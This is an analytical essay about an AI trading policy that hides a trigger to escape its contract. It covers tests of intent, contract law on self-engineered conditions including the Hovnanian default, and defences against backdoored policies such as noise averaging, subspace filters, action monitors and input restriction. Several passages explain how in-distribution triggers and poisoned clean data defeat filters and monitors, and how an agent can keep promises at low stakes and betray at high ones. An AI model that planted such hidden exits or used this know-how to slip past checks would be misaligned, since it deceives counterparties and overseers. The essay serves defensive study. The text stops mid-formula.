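B will rarely know A's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, at least on its own, the reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

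B could put a copy of A's trading program in a simulated market and let the price rise on its own on the fourth day. If the program then stops buying, this suggests it had been buying to cause the rise. If it keeps buying, the rise was not a sufficient reason by itself, although it could still be one of several. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of reasons is impractical.

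Fixing an outcome can also change what the agent knows or wants. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more likely than the one the test implies at face value, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

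A trading program might buy less after a price rise just because the commodity costs more. To rule this out, B needs a comparison, such as a rise of a different size that doesn't complete the pattern. Ward and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a game where GPT-4 had to get a user to say "banana". The model stopped trying when the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". If A's program stops buying only after a rise that completes the pattern, price sensitivity alone can't explain it.

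### Side effects that A foresaw

A might admit that it knew its purchase would end the contract, but insist that it only wanted the stock. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, deals with this kind of defence. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if the bomb goes off. Criminal law calls this *oblique intent*, and Ashton defines it with a threshold $C$ just below 1. An agent obliquely intends a side effect $s$ of its action if, according to its own beliefs, either

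$$
P(s \mid \text{action}) > C \quad \text{or} \quad P(s \mid \text{action and intended outcome}) > C
$$

The alternative condition covers an unreliable bomb. If it has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the plan succeeds and the insurer pays, they will certainly be dead, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths.

Suppose A buys stock for its other customers on the fourth day, knowing that the purchase will almost certainly complete the pattern and end the contract. A then obliquely intends the exit, even if it would have preferred to keep the contract. Or suppose A tries to push the price up to win a bet, with only a 30 percent chance of success. The exit is unlikely overall but nearly certain if the push works, so A obliquely intends the exit in this case too.

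Ashton's definition helps B in practice because it doesn't refer to the agent's utility. B has to show only what A believed would happen, not what A wanted. B must still show that A knew the trigger, because a purchase that completes a pattern A had never heard of is an accident.

### A policy that nobody told to leave

The hardest case for both accounts is a policy that produces its own trigger because A's owner kept selecting the versions that earned the most. The network doesn't need to represent the end of the contract as a goal for this to happen.

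On the definition that uses the agent's beliefs, such a policy does not intend its release. If its model of the world contains no link between buying and release, it cannot intend to cause the release by buying. It doesn't obliquely intend the release either, since it doesn't foresee it. The agent that ran past the coin is a close parallel. Training had rewarded it for getting the coin, and it got the coin reliably without intending to.

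Under the behavioural test, a policy produced by selection may or may not count as intending to raise the price. Selection may have produced a simple habit, such as buying heavily after the price has gone down, up and down. The policy would then keep buying even if the price were certain to rise anyway, so it would not count as intending the rise. But unnecessary purchases cost money, so further selection might favour versions that buy only when the price would not otherwise rise. Such a policy would stop buying once the rise was guaranteed, so it would count as intending the rise even though nobody had given it that intention.

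Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree for an agent that always finds the best response to any change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. They also cite Richens and Everitt, who found that an agent close to this ideal must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. So the more flexibly A's policy reaches the pattern by different routes, the more plausible it is that the policy represents what the pattern does. The two definitions may disagree about a policy with only a fixed habit, because such a policy is far from this ideal.

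B can also apply the tests to the owner. If the owner never noticed that the best-earning versions were leaving their contracts early, the owner did not intend the exit from B's contract. If the owner noticed and used one of them anyway, almost certain that it would leave the contract with B too, then on Ashton's account the owner obliquely intended the exit.

The statistical evidence would look much the same in all these cases. A policy shaped by selection would also leave when A gains, make pivotal trades and sometimes pay more than it needed to. B could therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that the exits were not a coincidence without being able to show that anyone intended them.

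## What do contracts and courts do when a party brings about its own way out?

How much the statistical evidence against A would help B in court depends partly on whether the contract mentions the event that released A.

A *condition* is a term that makes a contract's effects depend on an uncertain future event. A suspensive condition brings a duty into force when the event occurs, while a resolutive condition ends one. Finkenauer (2012) explains in *Condition and Time Term* that a condition may depend on a specific act by one party, such as paying the last instalment for goods. But a condition that depends only on a party later declaring that it wants the contract is usually invalid, because that party hasn't committed itself to anything.

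A hidden exit works like a resolutive condition that only one party knows about. The robot arm that fails when it starts a few degrees from its usual position comes close to the invalid kind, because parking the arm there takes A almost no effort and does little except express A's wish to miss the next order.

### Conditions brought about in bad faith

Suppose A's contract openly allows it to stop for good if the spot price ever closes above 120. The price is 118, and just before the close A buys enough to raise it to 121. The condition as written is now met, so A claims to be released from the contract.

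The Roman jurists Julian and Ulpian both recorded a rule that if a person who gains from the failure of a condition prevents it from being met, the condition counts as met. Finkenauer reports that Roman law also had the converse rule, under which a condition could count as unmet.

Under modern German law, a condition counts as satisfied if the party it would hurt prevents it in bad faith, and as not satisfied if the party it would help brings it about in bad faith (German Civil Code, *Conditions and specification of time*, section 162). A would therefore have to keep delivering as if the price had never closed above 120.

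The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, have a slightly different rule. Under Article 5.3.3, reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a party may not rely on a condition that it brought about by acting against good faith and fair dealing or its duty to co-operate. The article restricts only the party at fault. If the spot price later fell below the contract price, B might want to be free of the contract, and it seems B could still say that it had ended.

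Finkenauer says such rules are meant to stop a party from interfering in bad faith with the natural course of events. A may benefit if the price passes 120 by itself, but it may not push the price up in order to escape. Causing the event isn't bad faith by itself, however. If A had bought only its usual stock for B's orders, it would probably have acted in good faith even though its purchase pushed the price past 120. B would have to show bad faith, perhaps from the timing and cost of A's trades.

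Legal systems differ in how they reach this result. In 2012, according to Finkenauer, the German and Greek codes contained both halves of the rule, while the French, Swiss, Spanish and Italian codes contained only the half about preventing a condition. Austrian and Scottish courts had developed both halves through their decisions. English law treated such conduct as a breach of an unwritten term of the contract.

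### The English dispute over deemed fulfilment

English lawyers have argued mainly about the reverse case, in which a party stops the event that would have obliged it to pay. The dispute goes back to *Mackay v Dick*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1881. A buyer had agreed to pay for a steam digging machine if it could dig 350 cubic yards of clay a day on a properly prepared face of earth. The buyer never provided such a face, so nobody could test the machine fairly.

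The House of Lords held that the buyer had to pay, but its judges gave different reasons, as Candey's *No Doctrine of Deemed Fulfilment in English Law* explains. Lord Watson treated the test as passed because the buyer had prevented it. Lord Blackburn reasoned that the buyer had to keep and pay for the machine unless it failed a proper test, and it had not failed one. Lord Selborne agreed with both.

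Lord Watson's idea, known as *deemed fulfilment*, came up again in a dispute over three second-hand oil tankers. The buyers had to pay deposits totalling $4.94 million into accounts that a third party would open. They broke the contracts by not sending the documents needed to open the accounts, so the deposits never fell due. The sellers ended the contracts. By then the tankers were worth more than the buyers had agreed to pay, so the sellers had lost nothing and a claim for damages was nearly worthless. They claimed the deposits as a debt instead.

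The sellers won in arbitration, lost in the High Court and won again in the Court of Appeal in 2024. Gatehouse Chambers' *King Crude Carriers SA -v- Ridgebury November LLC [2024] EWCA Civ 719* (2024) summarises that court's reasoning that a deposit is meant to secure a sum that may exceed the seller's loss, and that the parties can't have intended the buyers to escape paying it by breaking the contract.

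In November 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. The court's own summary, *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), describes deemed fulfilment as a fiction that has no place in English law. The judges saw no principled way to confine it, and applying it generally would upset settled rules, such as those on when ownership of goods passes. They thought damages dealt adequately with the buyers' breach. Hausfeld's *King Crude* notes that parties who want deemed fulfilment can still write it into their contract. Kennedy and Morton welcome the certainty in *The Death of Deemed Fulfilment*, although they had agreed with the Court of Appeal's result.

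A's position is closer to the one in *Thompson v Asda MFI Group Plc* (1988). A company sold a subsidiary, whose employees then lost their rights under the group's share option scheme. The judge refused to treat the scheme as containing an unwritten promise not to sell. He held that English law has no general rule against a party escaping an obligation through its own acts, unless those acts breach a duty owed to the other party. The Supreme Court endorsed his view that the terms of the contract decide such cases.

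In England, B would therefore need a term, written or implied, forbidding A from pushing the price above 120. A court might imply such a term more readily than a promise never to sell a subsidiary, but B couldn't count on it.

If B did prove a breach, the choice between the German and English approaches would matter less than it did for the tanker sellers. A wants to leave when the spot price $S$ is above the contract price $P$, which is when B loses by having to buy elsewhere. With $q$ units a day and $n$ days left, A's gain and B's loss are both

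$$
G = nq(S-P)
$$

If the spot price is 130, the contract price is 100, and the contract covers 100 units a day for another 60 days, $G$ is 180,000. If B has a two-thirds chance of winning in court, A still expects to keep 60,000, before legal costs and damage to its reputation. When damages only compensate B, they remove all of A's expected gain only if B is certain to win, so the difficulty of proving that A engineered the trigger also weakens the deterrent.

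### A default made to order

The best-known modern case of an engineered condition involves *credit default swaps*, contracts that work like insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if a defined credit event occurs. In North America, one such event was a company's failure, for any reason, to pay at least $1 million when due, after any grace period.

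In early 2017, the American housebuilder Hovnanian needed to refinance its debt and was having trouble finding lenders. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes a plan by a manager at GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone. GSO would buy credit default swaps, which would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted, and lend the company money at a low interest rate. In return for the loan, Hovnanian would default on purpose. The manager studied Hovnanian's debts to find a default large enough to trigger the swaps but too small to make its other debts fall due.

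Hovnanian announced the deal on 28 December 2017. A subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's 8 percent notes. Hovnanian would not pay the subsidiary the $1.04 million of interest due on 1 May 2018, but would pay all other holders of the notes. The missed payment exceeded the threshold by only $40,000.

The default alone would have earned GSO little. A protection seller's payout is roughly

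$$
\text{payout} = N(1-R)
$$

where $N$ is the amount of debt covered and $R$ is the price, per dollar of face value, of the company's cheapest eligible bond. Hovnanian's existing bonds traded at about face value, so $R$ was close to 1. The deal therefore also created a 22-year bond with an interest rate of only 5 percent. K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports that some observers expected it to trade at 50 cents on the dollar and that GSO held $333 million of protection. At that price, GSO would have received about $167 million because one part of Hovnanian had not paid another part $1.04 million.

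Solus, an investment firm that had sold $260.5 million of protection, tried to outbid GSO. It also offered Hovnanian cheap financing, on terms that would put the company in default to Solus if any missed payment triggered the swaps. Hovnanian preferred GSO's offer, and Solus sued on 11 January 2018. Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint* (2018) alleged fraud and market manipulation and compared the scheme to homeowners burning down their own insured houses.

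The judge refused to block the deal. She held that money could compensate Solus if it won later, and she did not decide whether the deal was lawful. She also thought the swap market could change its own rules.

On 24 April 2018, three divisions of the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* that such events "may constitute market manipulation". Traders price swaps on the assumption that companies try to avoid default, and deliberate defaults undermine that assumption.

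Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May as agreed. The parties settled on 30 May, shortly before the grace period ended. GSO released Hovnanian from its promise to default and agreed not to support any future failure to pay. Hovnanian paid the overdue interest, and no credit event occurred. Solus dropped the case, and no court ruled on whether the plan was manipulation. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian kept its cheap financing.

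GSO's use of Hovnanian resembles A's use of an accomplice to complete a price pattern, since Hovnanian was not a party to any of the swaps. But Solus knew the condition from the start and read about the planned default four months in advance. It had time to make a rival offer, go to court and wait for regulators to react, whereas B would learn of a hidden exit only when the deliveries stopped.

### The 2019 amendment

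The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard terms for swaps, responded with its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*. Under the new test, a missed payment counts only if it results from or causes a deterioration in the company's credit or finances, so being short of money at the time isn't enough.

A committee of market participants applies the test, and ISDA gives it a list of signs to weigh. Hovnanian's plan would have matched most of the signs against counting a missed payment:

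| Sign that a missed payment should not count | Hovnanian's plan |
|---|---|
| An arrangement with an essential purpose of producing a gain on the swaps | GSO's financing required the default |
| New debt that is likely to be the cheapest eligible bond | The 5 percent bond |
| No right for other creditors to demand early repayment | The missed payment was too small to create one |
| Enough money to pay, and no technical reason for not paying | The court found that Hovnanian could pay |
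| Only affiliates or other friendly holders go unpaid | A subsidiary held the notes |

Signs that a missed payment should count as a credit event include earlier financial distress, many unpaid creditors and a failed attempt to refinance. A separate change reduces the effect of bonds issued at a large discount. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) reports that the new terms took effect on 27 January 2020 for swaps on companies, but not for swaps on governments. More than 1,300 parties had agreed to apply the terms to existing swaps.

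ISDA's former chief executive, Robert Pickel, had told the court in the Hovnanian case that the market needed a bright line, and that banning engineered defaults would require an inquiry into the company's intent. After ISDA published the amendment, Jones Day's *Decision Time For The ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* (2019) said that it might discourage engineered defaults but also make the decisions more subjective and uncertain.

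The amendment partly avoids Pickel's problem because its test concerns causes instead of motives, although the list of signs still refers to purpose. ISDA accepts that the test may exclude innocent missed payments, such as those caused by a clerical error that does the company no harm. The committee may presume that the requirement is met if it has no information suggesting otherwise, and it has no duty to investigate, so a well-hidden arrangement could still succeed. Hovnanian's plan was easy to recognise because the company had described the default in its public filings.

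The new test for missed payments also doesn't cover loans that prevent a default. Bloomberg describes a loan to the newspaper chain McClatchy that market participants believed was meant to reward traders who had bet that the parent company would keep paying its debts. This is another example of the mirror case, in which a lender helps stop a condition from being met.

### An exit that nobody wrote down

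Section 162, Article 5.3.3 and the ISDA amendment all concern a condition in the contract. The court or committee decides whether the event meets the condition, then asks how the event came about. A's contract in the running example has no such condition. A must deliver for 100 days, and if A stops on day 40, it is normally in breach whatever happened to the price. B doesn't need to prove that A engineered anything, or even that the policy has a hidden exit.

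In court, then, a hidden exit is worth less to A than an openly agreed escape clause. It helps A more if A can pass the stop off as a fault and rely on a clause that excuses failures beyond its control. That clause is a written condition, so evidence that A caused the failure would matter again. A hidden exit also helps A if B can't sue in practice, for example because A is abroad or has no assets. B may have asked for a frozen policy because it did not expect a court to help.

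The case is harder if the contract obliges A only to run the frozen policy and B to accept whatever the policy does. A could then argue that it kept its promise by running the correct file every day. A court would have to decide whether B had agreed to a trigger it had never heard of. Rules about conditions fit this situation badly, and B would probably do better to claim that A deceived it about the policy before they signed.

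### After the policy has acted

When a German court treats a condition as not satisfied, it changes what the parties owe each other. But the hidden exit depends on the observed prices, which no judgment alters. If the exit is permanent, the policy will still block delivery after B has won. A's owner would have to replace or override the policy, which the frozen-file arrangement was supposed to prevent.

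A judgment also cannot supply B's factory with the goods it lacked months earlier. The judge in the Hovnanian case was willing to wait because the harm was financial and she had no evidence that the defendants would be unable to pay. The missed payment also could not lead to a payout on the swaps until the grace period ended, a committee recognised the default, and an auction set the price of the bonds. The parties used the grace period to call off the default.

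A's policy has no such delay unless someone builds one in. Once the policy has acted, B can recover only what A can pay, or what someone else has held back from A, such as money in escrow or control over the goods. The tanker sellers had bargained for a deposit of this kind, but the deposit depended on the buyers sending the documents needed to open the account.

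## What could a counterparty demand before it relies on the commitment?

Since B may recover little after the policy has acted, it has to decide before signing what the promise is worth and what would make it safer. Some invented payoffs show which numbers matter. B gains 100 if A keeps its word for the whole contract and loses 150 if A exits. If $q$ is the probability that A exits, B should accept only if

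$$
100(1-q) - 150q > 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad q < 0.4
$$

B can therefore accept some risk, but the risk makes the promise less valuable. At $q$ = 30 percent, B's expected gain is 25 instead of 100.

A gains 50 by exiting. It pays $c$ = 10 to engineer the trigger and a penalty of 200 if B catches it, which happens with probability $d$. The exit is profitable for A if

$$
50 - c - 200d > 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad d < 0.2 \quad \text{when } c = 10
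$$

If B has at least a one in five chance of catching A, and A actually pays the 200, A has no reason to engineer its trigger. The remaining risk is an accidental exit, which has a probability of about 1 percent over the contract in the running example. B can try to raise $c$ or $d$, reduce the 50 that A gains, or reduce its own loss of 150.

### Is a commitment worth anything if B can't see it clearly?

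Game theorists have asked a similar question about ordinary commitments. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first player's move removes the advantage of moving first. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates this with an example of two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's profit comes first in each cell.

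| | Follower produces a normal amount | Follower produces a small amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a normal amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, each produces a normal amount and earns 6. If the leader can visibly commit to a large amount, the follower does best by producing a small amount, and the leader earns 7.

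Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice through a signal that is occasionally wrong. If she is certain that the leader will produce a large amount, she will treat any other signal as an error and produce a small amount anyway. The leader can then produce a normal amount and earn 10. She should foresee this, so her certainty was unjustified. The only stable outcome in which neither firm randomises is the one where both earn 6.

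B could make the same mistake with A's policy. If B is so sure of A's honesty that it would dismiss a worrying test result as a fluke, the test does not deter A from planting an exit.

Bagwell's result depends on the players not randomising. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has an equilibrium with randomised choices, close to the original commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the game above, suppose 1 percent of signals are wrong. The leader can then produce a large amount 99.5 percent of the time, while the follower always trusts a signal of "large" and responds to a signal of "normal" with a small amount only 24 percent of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy, and the leader earns 6.98, almost the full 7. The follower has a reason to take the signal seriously because the leader occasionally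 produces the normal amount. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in nearly all games of this type, with any number of players, at least one of the outcomes without noise approximately survives a little noise.

Experienced players also went against Bagwell's prediction when Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play a game like his with signals of varying quality. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, followers tended to ignore small amounts of noise and respond to what they saw, so leaders often committed.

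Looking may also cost money, as testing a policy does. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the leader, because the follower has no reason to pay for information she thinks she already has. In the paper's model, commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the more general point that people are hardly ever certain what someone else has done, so looking is usually worth something to them. This is certainly true of B, which has good reasons to doubt A. B should test at least some policies even when it expects to find nothing, and refuse the contract if a test goes badly.

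### Could AI systems verify each other's promises?

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines an agent's ability to commit as its ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own. If the agent has a hidden way out of its commitment, the two pictures differ. According to the essay, large neural networks are unlikely to be able to read each other's intentions by inspecting each other's internals. It also considers a more capable system that checks promises for everyone. If several agents built this system together, none of them could easily bias it in secret. But it would take a lot of resources, and the agents would commit them only if the contracts it made possible were worth more.

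One reader of the essay suggested that agents could instead run copies of each other in invented situations, including ones with a chance to betray. Another thought that checking a network's behaviour might be enough if the agent binds itself to using that network, as B does with its frozen policy. Such tests catch an agent that betrays whenever it would benefit, but a policy that breaks the commitment only in response to a hidden trigger will pass unless one of the invented situations happens to contain that trigger.

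The essay also gives a reason to be cautious about reputation, which may account for much of A's penalty of 200. An agent may keep its word while the stakes are low and break it once they rise. B can therefore infer little about how A will behave on a very large contract from its good record on ten small ones.

### Making the trigger more expensive

B could ask that the policy read average prices instead of closing prices. On Polymarket, the change to 60-second averages meant that a push in the last ten seconds moved the final price only a sixth as far. If A therefore needs six times as much trading to produce its pattern, and the cost rises in proportion, $c$ goes from 10 to 60. A then loses 10 by exiting even if nobody ever catches it:

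$$
50 - 60 - 200 \times 0 = -10
$$

This calculation assumes that A has already fixed its trigger. If A knows about the averaging when it trains the policy, it can choose a pattern made of smaller moves in the average. B could respond by rounding the averages to whole numbers, which leaves less room for a key. But near a rounding boundary, a tiny change in the average shifts the rounded value by a whole unit. A can wait for a day when the average is 99.49 near the end of the day, then make a small purchase that turns the 99 into a 100.

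A delay mainly reduces A's gain. If the policy receives every price a week late, A has to keep delivering for a week after it has completed the pattern. With 60 days left on the contract, this would cut the gain from 50 to about 44. The delay also gives an observer a week to look for signs of manipulation before the policy reacts, which might raise $d$. The disadvantage is that A has to buy its stock using week-old prices.

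Neither measure helps much with inputs that A controls completely. If the trigger is a series of stock levels in A's own warehouse, A can produce it for almost nothing, and it would still cost very little if the cost rose sixfold.

### Adding noise to the policy's inputs

B could also ask a trusted machine to add random noise to everything the policy observes. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of this for networks whose output is a number between −1 and 1. Instead of running the network $h$ once on the input $x$, the machine runs it on many noisy copies and averages the answers:

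$$
\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,h(x+t)\,] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x+t_i)
$$

Each $t_i$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. About 1,060 copies are enough to bring the result within 0.1 of the true average 99 percent of the time, however many numbers the input contains. Processing that many copies takes little computation for a small network that decides once a day, but a lot for a large language model that acts every few seconds.

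Averaging helps because a rare trigger occupies a small region of the space of possible inputs. When the input lies in that region, most of its noisy copies fall outside it, and their normal answers outvote the planted one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$
|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert
$$

Here $e\sqrt{2}$ is about 3.84. Suppose −1 means "stop", 1 means "deliver", and anything above zero counts as a delivery. A trigger that differs from an ordinary input by a tenth of $\sigma$ can then shift the averaged output by at most 0.38, so a policy that would otherwise output 0.9 still delivers. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds even if A designed the network to cheat.

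But B has to know how large the trigger might be, because the bound is not useful for changes much larger than $\sigma$. Suppose the price normally stays at 100, and the trigger is four closes at 99, 100, 99 and 100. This differs from four closes at 100 by a distance of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$, so $\sigma$ has to be about 14 to give the same protection as before. The policy would then receive a price of 100 as a number below 86 or above 114 about a third of the time.

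If A knows $\sigma$ in advance, it can use a larger pattern or error correction. B can raise $\sigma$ in turn, but only at a cost in accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the inputs, the average error grows by at most

$$
2L\sigma\sqrt{n}
$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $L$ measures how quickly the right answer changes when the inputs change. For decisions about when to buy stock, $L$ may be large, because small price differences matter. But under this contract the right answer to "Should A deliver today?" is always yes, so $L$ is zero and even heavy noise does no harm to that decision. This suggests giving the two decisions to separate programs.

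### Filtering out unusual states

A filter tries to remove only the parts of an input that don't belong, whereas noise blurs every input equally. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, record states from an environment without triggers and use them to estimate a "safe subspace" in which ordinary states vary. They then project each new state onto that subspace before the policy receives it.

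Suppose the policy reads the price of the commodity in two cities, and the two always rise and fall together. On a graph with one price on each axis, the recorded states lie close to a straight line. If one price suddenly rises while the other falls, the new point is off the line, and the filter moves it to the nearest point on the line. In general, if $\hat\mu$ is the average recorded state and the columns of $U$ are the main directions in which the recorded states vary, the filtered state is

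$$
\hat s = \hat\mu + UU^{\top}(s - \hat\mu)
$$

Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy performs almost as well as the best possible one if there is enough clean data and the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. The method also worked well on two Atari games.

The proviso rules out much of what A would use. If the trigger is prices in both cities falling, rising, falling and rising together, every point is already on the line, so the filter changes nothing.

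Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how much this matters. They tested the filter on programs that control mobile phone networks, with a state made up of eight measurements over 20 time steps. They planted backdoors with four different methods. When the trigger lay entirely outside the safe subspace, the filter restored all the lost performance in every case, even with as few as eight clean samples. They then let the trigger alter the ordinary measurements freely:

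| Backdoor method | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost performance restored |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

An alarm based on how far a state lies from the subspace did little better than guessing for the three methods in the lower rows. States with a trigger sometimes looked more normal than states without one.

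A more flexible filter did much better in the same tests. Uddin and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct ordinary states and used its reconstruction in place of the observed state, which restored 95 to 100 percent of the lost performance. But their triggers were edits to the measurements, which probably produced combinations that a real phone network would rarely or never show, whereas A's price pattern comes from a real market. In-distribution triggers like A's are hard to filter out because a filter that gets better at leaving real states unchanged also preserves triggers made of those states more accurately.

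Repairing the state also makes less sense here, because when A moves the price, the altered price is the true one. Uddin and colleagues assume that the attacker alters what the policy observes but not the true state, so the filter has a true state to recover.

B should also choose the clean data itself, from periods before A had any reason to produce the pattern. When a tenth of the data used to estimate the subspace contained triggers, the filter learned to treat the trigger as normal, and its success against BadRL in the harder test fell from 99.9 percent to zero.

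### Watching the policy's actions

A policy may do something unusual even when it is responding to an ordinary state, so *PolicyGuard* checks each action together with the state in which the policy took it, without needing access to the weights. It records 20,000 games without a trigger and uses them to train a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. During use, the model gives a high uncertainty score to a combination of state and action unlike anything in the recordings. The model needs complete games, so the method attaches endings from recorded games to a game in progress and averages the scores.

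The researchers tested the method on seven games and report its accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.856 when the trigger was a patch on the screen and 0.859 when it was another player's moves, so the more natural triggers were no harder to detect. The method also worked when the backdoor was a separate program attached to the policy, with averages of 0.868 and 0.878. Several other defences did no better than chance in that test.

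These scores still leave many false alarms. Against a newer attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75 percent of backdoored steps and raised an alarm on 10 percent of normal ones. If A's policy makes one decision a day and the exit fires on one of the 100 days, B can expect about ten false alarms and a 75 percent chance of detecting the exit. Each alarm would have only about a 7 percent chance of being real.

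In the running example, B can notice a missed delivery without an alarm, so a monitor is useful to B only if it can overrule the policy in time. Suppose a third party runs the monitor, and every alarm leads to a delivery from A's stock. False alarms then do no harm, since A had to deliver anyway. If the monitor blocks three exits in four, A's expected gain from exiting falls from 50 to 12.5, only 2.5 more than the cost of the trigger. A slightly more than 1 percent chance of being caught would then deter A.

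A could try to make the planted behaviour less conspicuous, for example by delivering slightly poor goods instead of stopping. *PolicyGuard* tested something similar in two of the games, with planted actions only slightly different from normal ones. The policy did not learn the backdoor until backdoor examples made up more than 40 percent of the training data. By then the policy played badly without the trigger, and its planted actions stood out again. This is encouraging for B, although a trading policy might be easier to train this way than a policy for a simulated wrestler.

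### Barring the policy from what A can influence

The surest way to prevent an engineered trigger is to let the policy observe only things that A can't change. To find out which these are, B can draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Ward and colleagues use diagrams of this kind in their work on intention, with squares for decisions, circles for events and diamonds for what an agent gains. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can observe. A's exit appears as the chain

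$$
\text{A's trades} \rightarrow \text{spot price} \rightarrow \text{policy stops} \rightarrow \text{A's profit}
$$

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its gain. If B removes the arrow from the spot price to the policy, trading no longer has any effect on whether the policy stops. In general, if $O$ is the set of things the policy observes, B should allow only

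$$
O_{\text{safe}} = \{\,V \in O : \text{no chain of arrows leads from any action of A to } V\,\}
$$

The actions must include those of A's owner, staff and other programs, because any of them could produce the trigger. Applied to the running example, the check gives the following results:

| What the policy observes | How A could influence it | What A loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spot price | By trading | A guide to when stock is cheap |
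| A's stock level | Directly | A guide to how much to buy |
| B's orders on the spot market | By delivering late | Very little |
| Price in a distant market | By trading, if the markets are linked | Indirect information about the spot price |
| Date | It can't | The number of days left |

A simple calculation shows what the loss might amount to. Suppose A has to buy stock once a week and can choose any of five days. On each day the price is 95 or 105 with equal probability, independently of the other days. A policy that sees the price waits for a 95 and pays 105 only if all five days are expensive, so it pays on average

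$$
95 + 10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 95.3
$$

A policy without access to the local price pays 100 on average, nearly 5 percent more than one that has it. If the policy instead uses a distant price that is high or low together with the local one on 80 percent of days, it pays about 97.2, which keeps about 60 percent of the saving. If A's profit margin is 2 percent, the remaining extra cost might still be too high for A to accept the contract.

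The distant price is safe only if A can't move it, and A might move it indirectly, because price changes can spread from one market to another, as they do between Bitcoin exchanges. B could also easily leave an arrow out of the diagram, such as one for its own reaction to a late delivery or for a fund that responds to A's orders.

An easier solution is to divide the work between two programs. One reads the prices and buys stock for a warehouse that a third party controls. The other, which is much simpler, reads only the date and ships the agreed quantity to B every day. Since the buying program no longer controls deliveries, a hidden behaviour in it can harm B only by letting the warehouse run empty. If the warehouse holds enough stock for ten days, B has that long to find another supplier.

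*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is sceptical of such divisions in a complex agent, because a dishonest agent might still misuse parts that look trustworthy on their own. The objection is weaker for a fixed daily delivery than for a promise that calls for judgement, such as "negotiate on B's behalf". A program that keeps such a promise needs a lot of information about the world, including much that A can influence.

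### A deposit held by a third party

B may not be able to rule out every trigger, but it can make the exit unprofitable. Suppose A pays a deposit $D$ to a third party before the contract begins, and B receives it if A stops delivering for any reason. Even if nobody can prove that A engineered anything, the exit is profitable only if

$$
50 - 10 - D > 0
$$

A deposit of 40 therefore removes A's gain, and a slightly larger one makes the exit a loss. If averaged prices have already raised the cost of the trigger to 30, a deposit of 20 is enough to remove the gain.

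The deposit also reduces B's loss, so B can accept a higher risk of exit. B's condition becomes

$$
100(1-q) - (150 - D)q > 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad q < \frac{100}{250 - D}
$$

| Deposit | A's gain from an exit that B never proves | Highest risk of exit that B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 40 | 0 | 48% |
| 100 | −60 | 67% |
| 150 | −110 | 100% |

If the deposit were above 250, B would gain more if A failed than if A delivered. If B had discovered the trigger, it could push the price itself, set off the exit and collect the money. The parties can avoid this by keeping the deposit below 250 or by sending any excess to someone else.

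The rule that A loses the deposit for any failure is important. If A loses it only when B proves that A engineered the trigger, the deposit has to satisfy

$$
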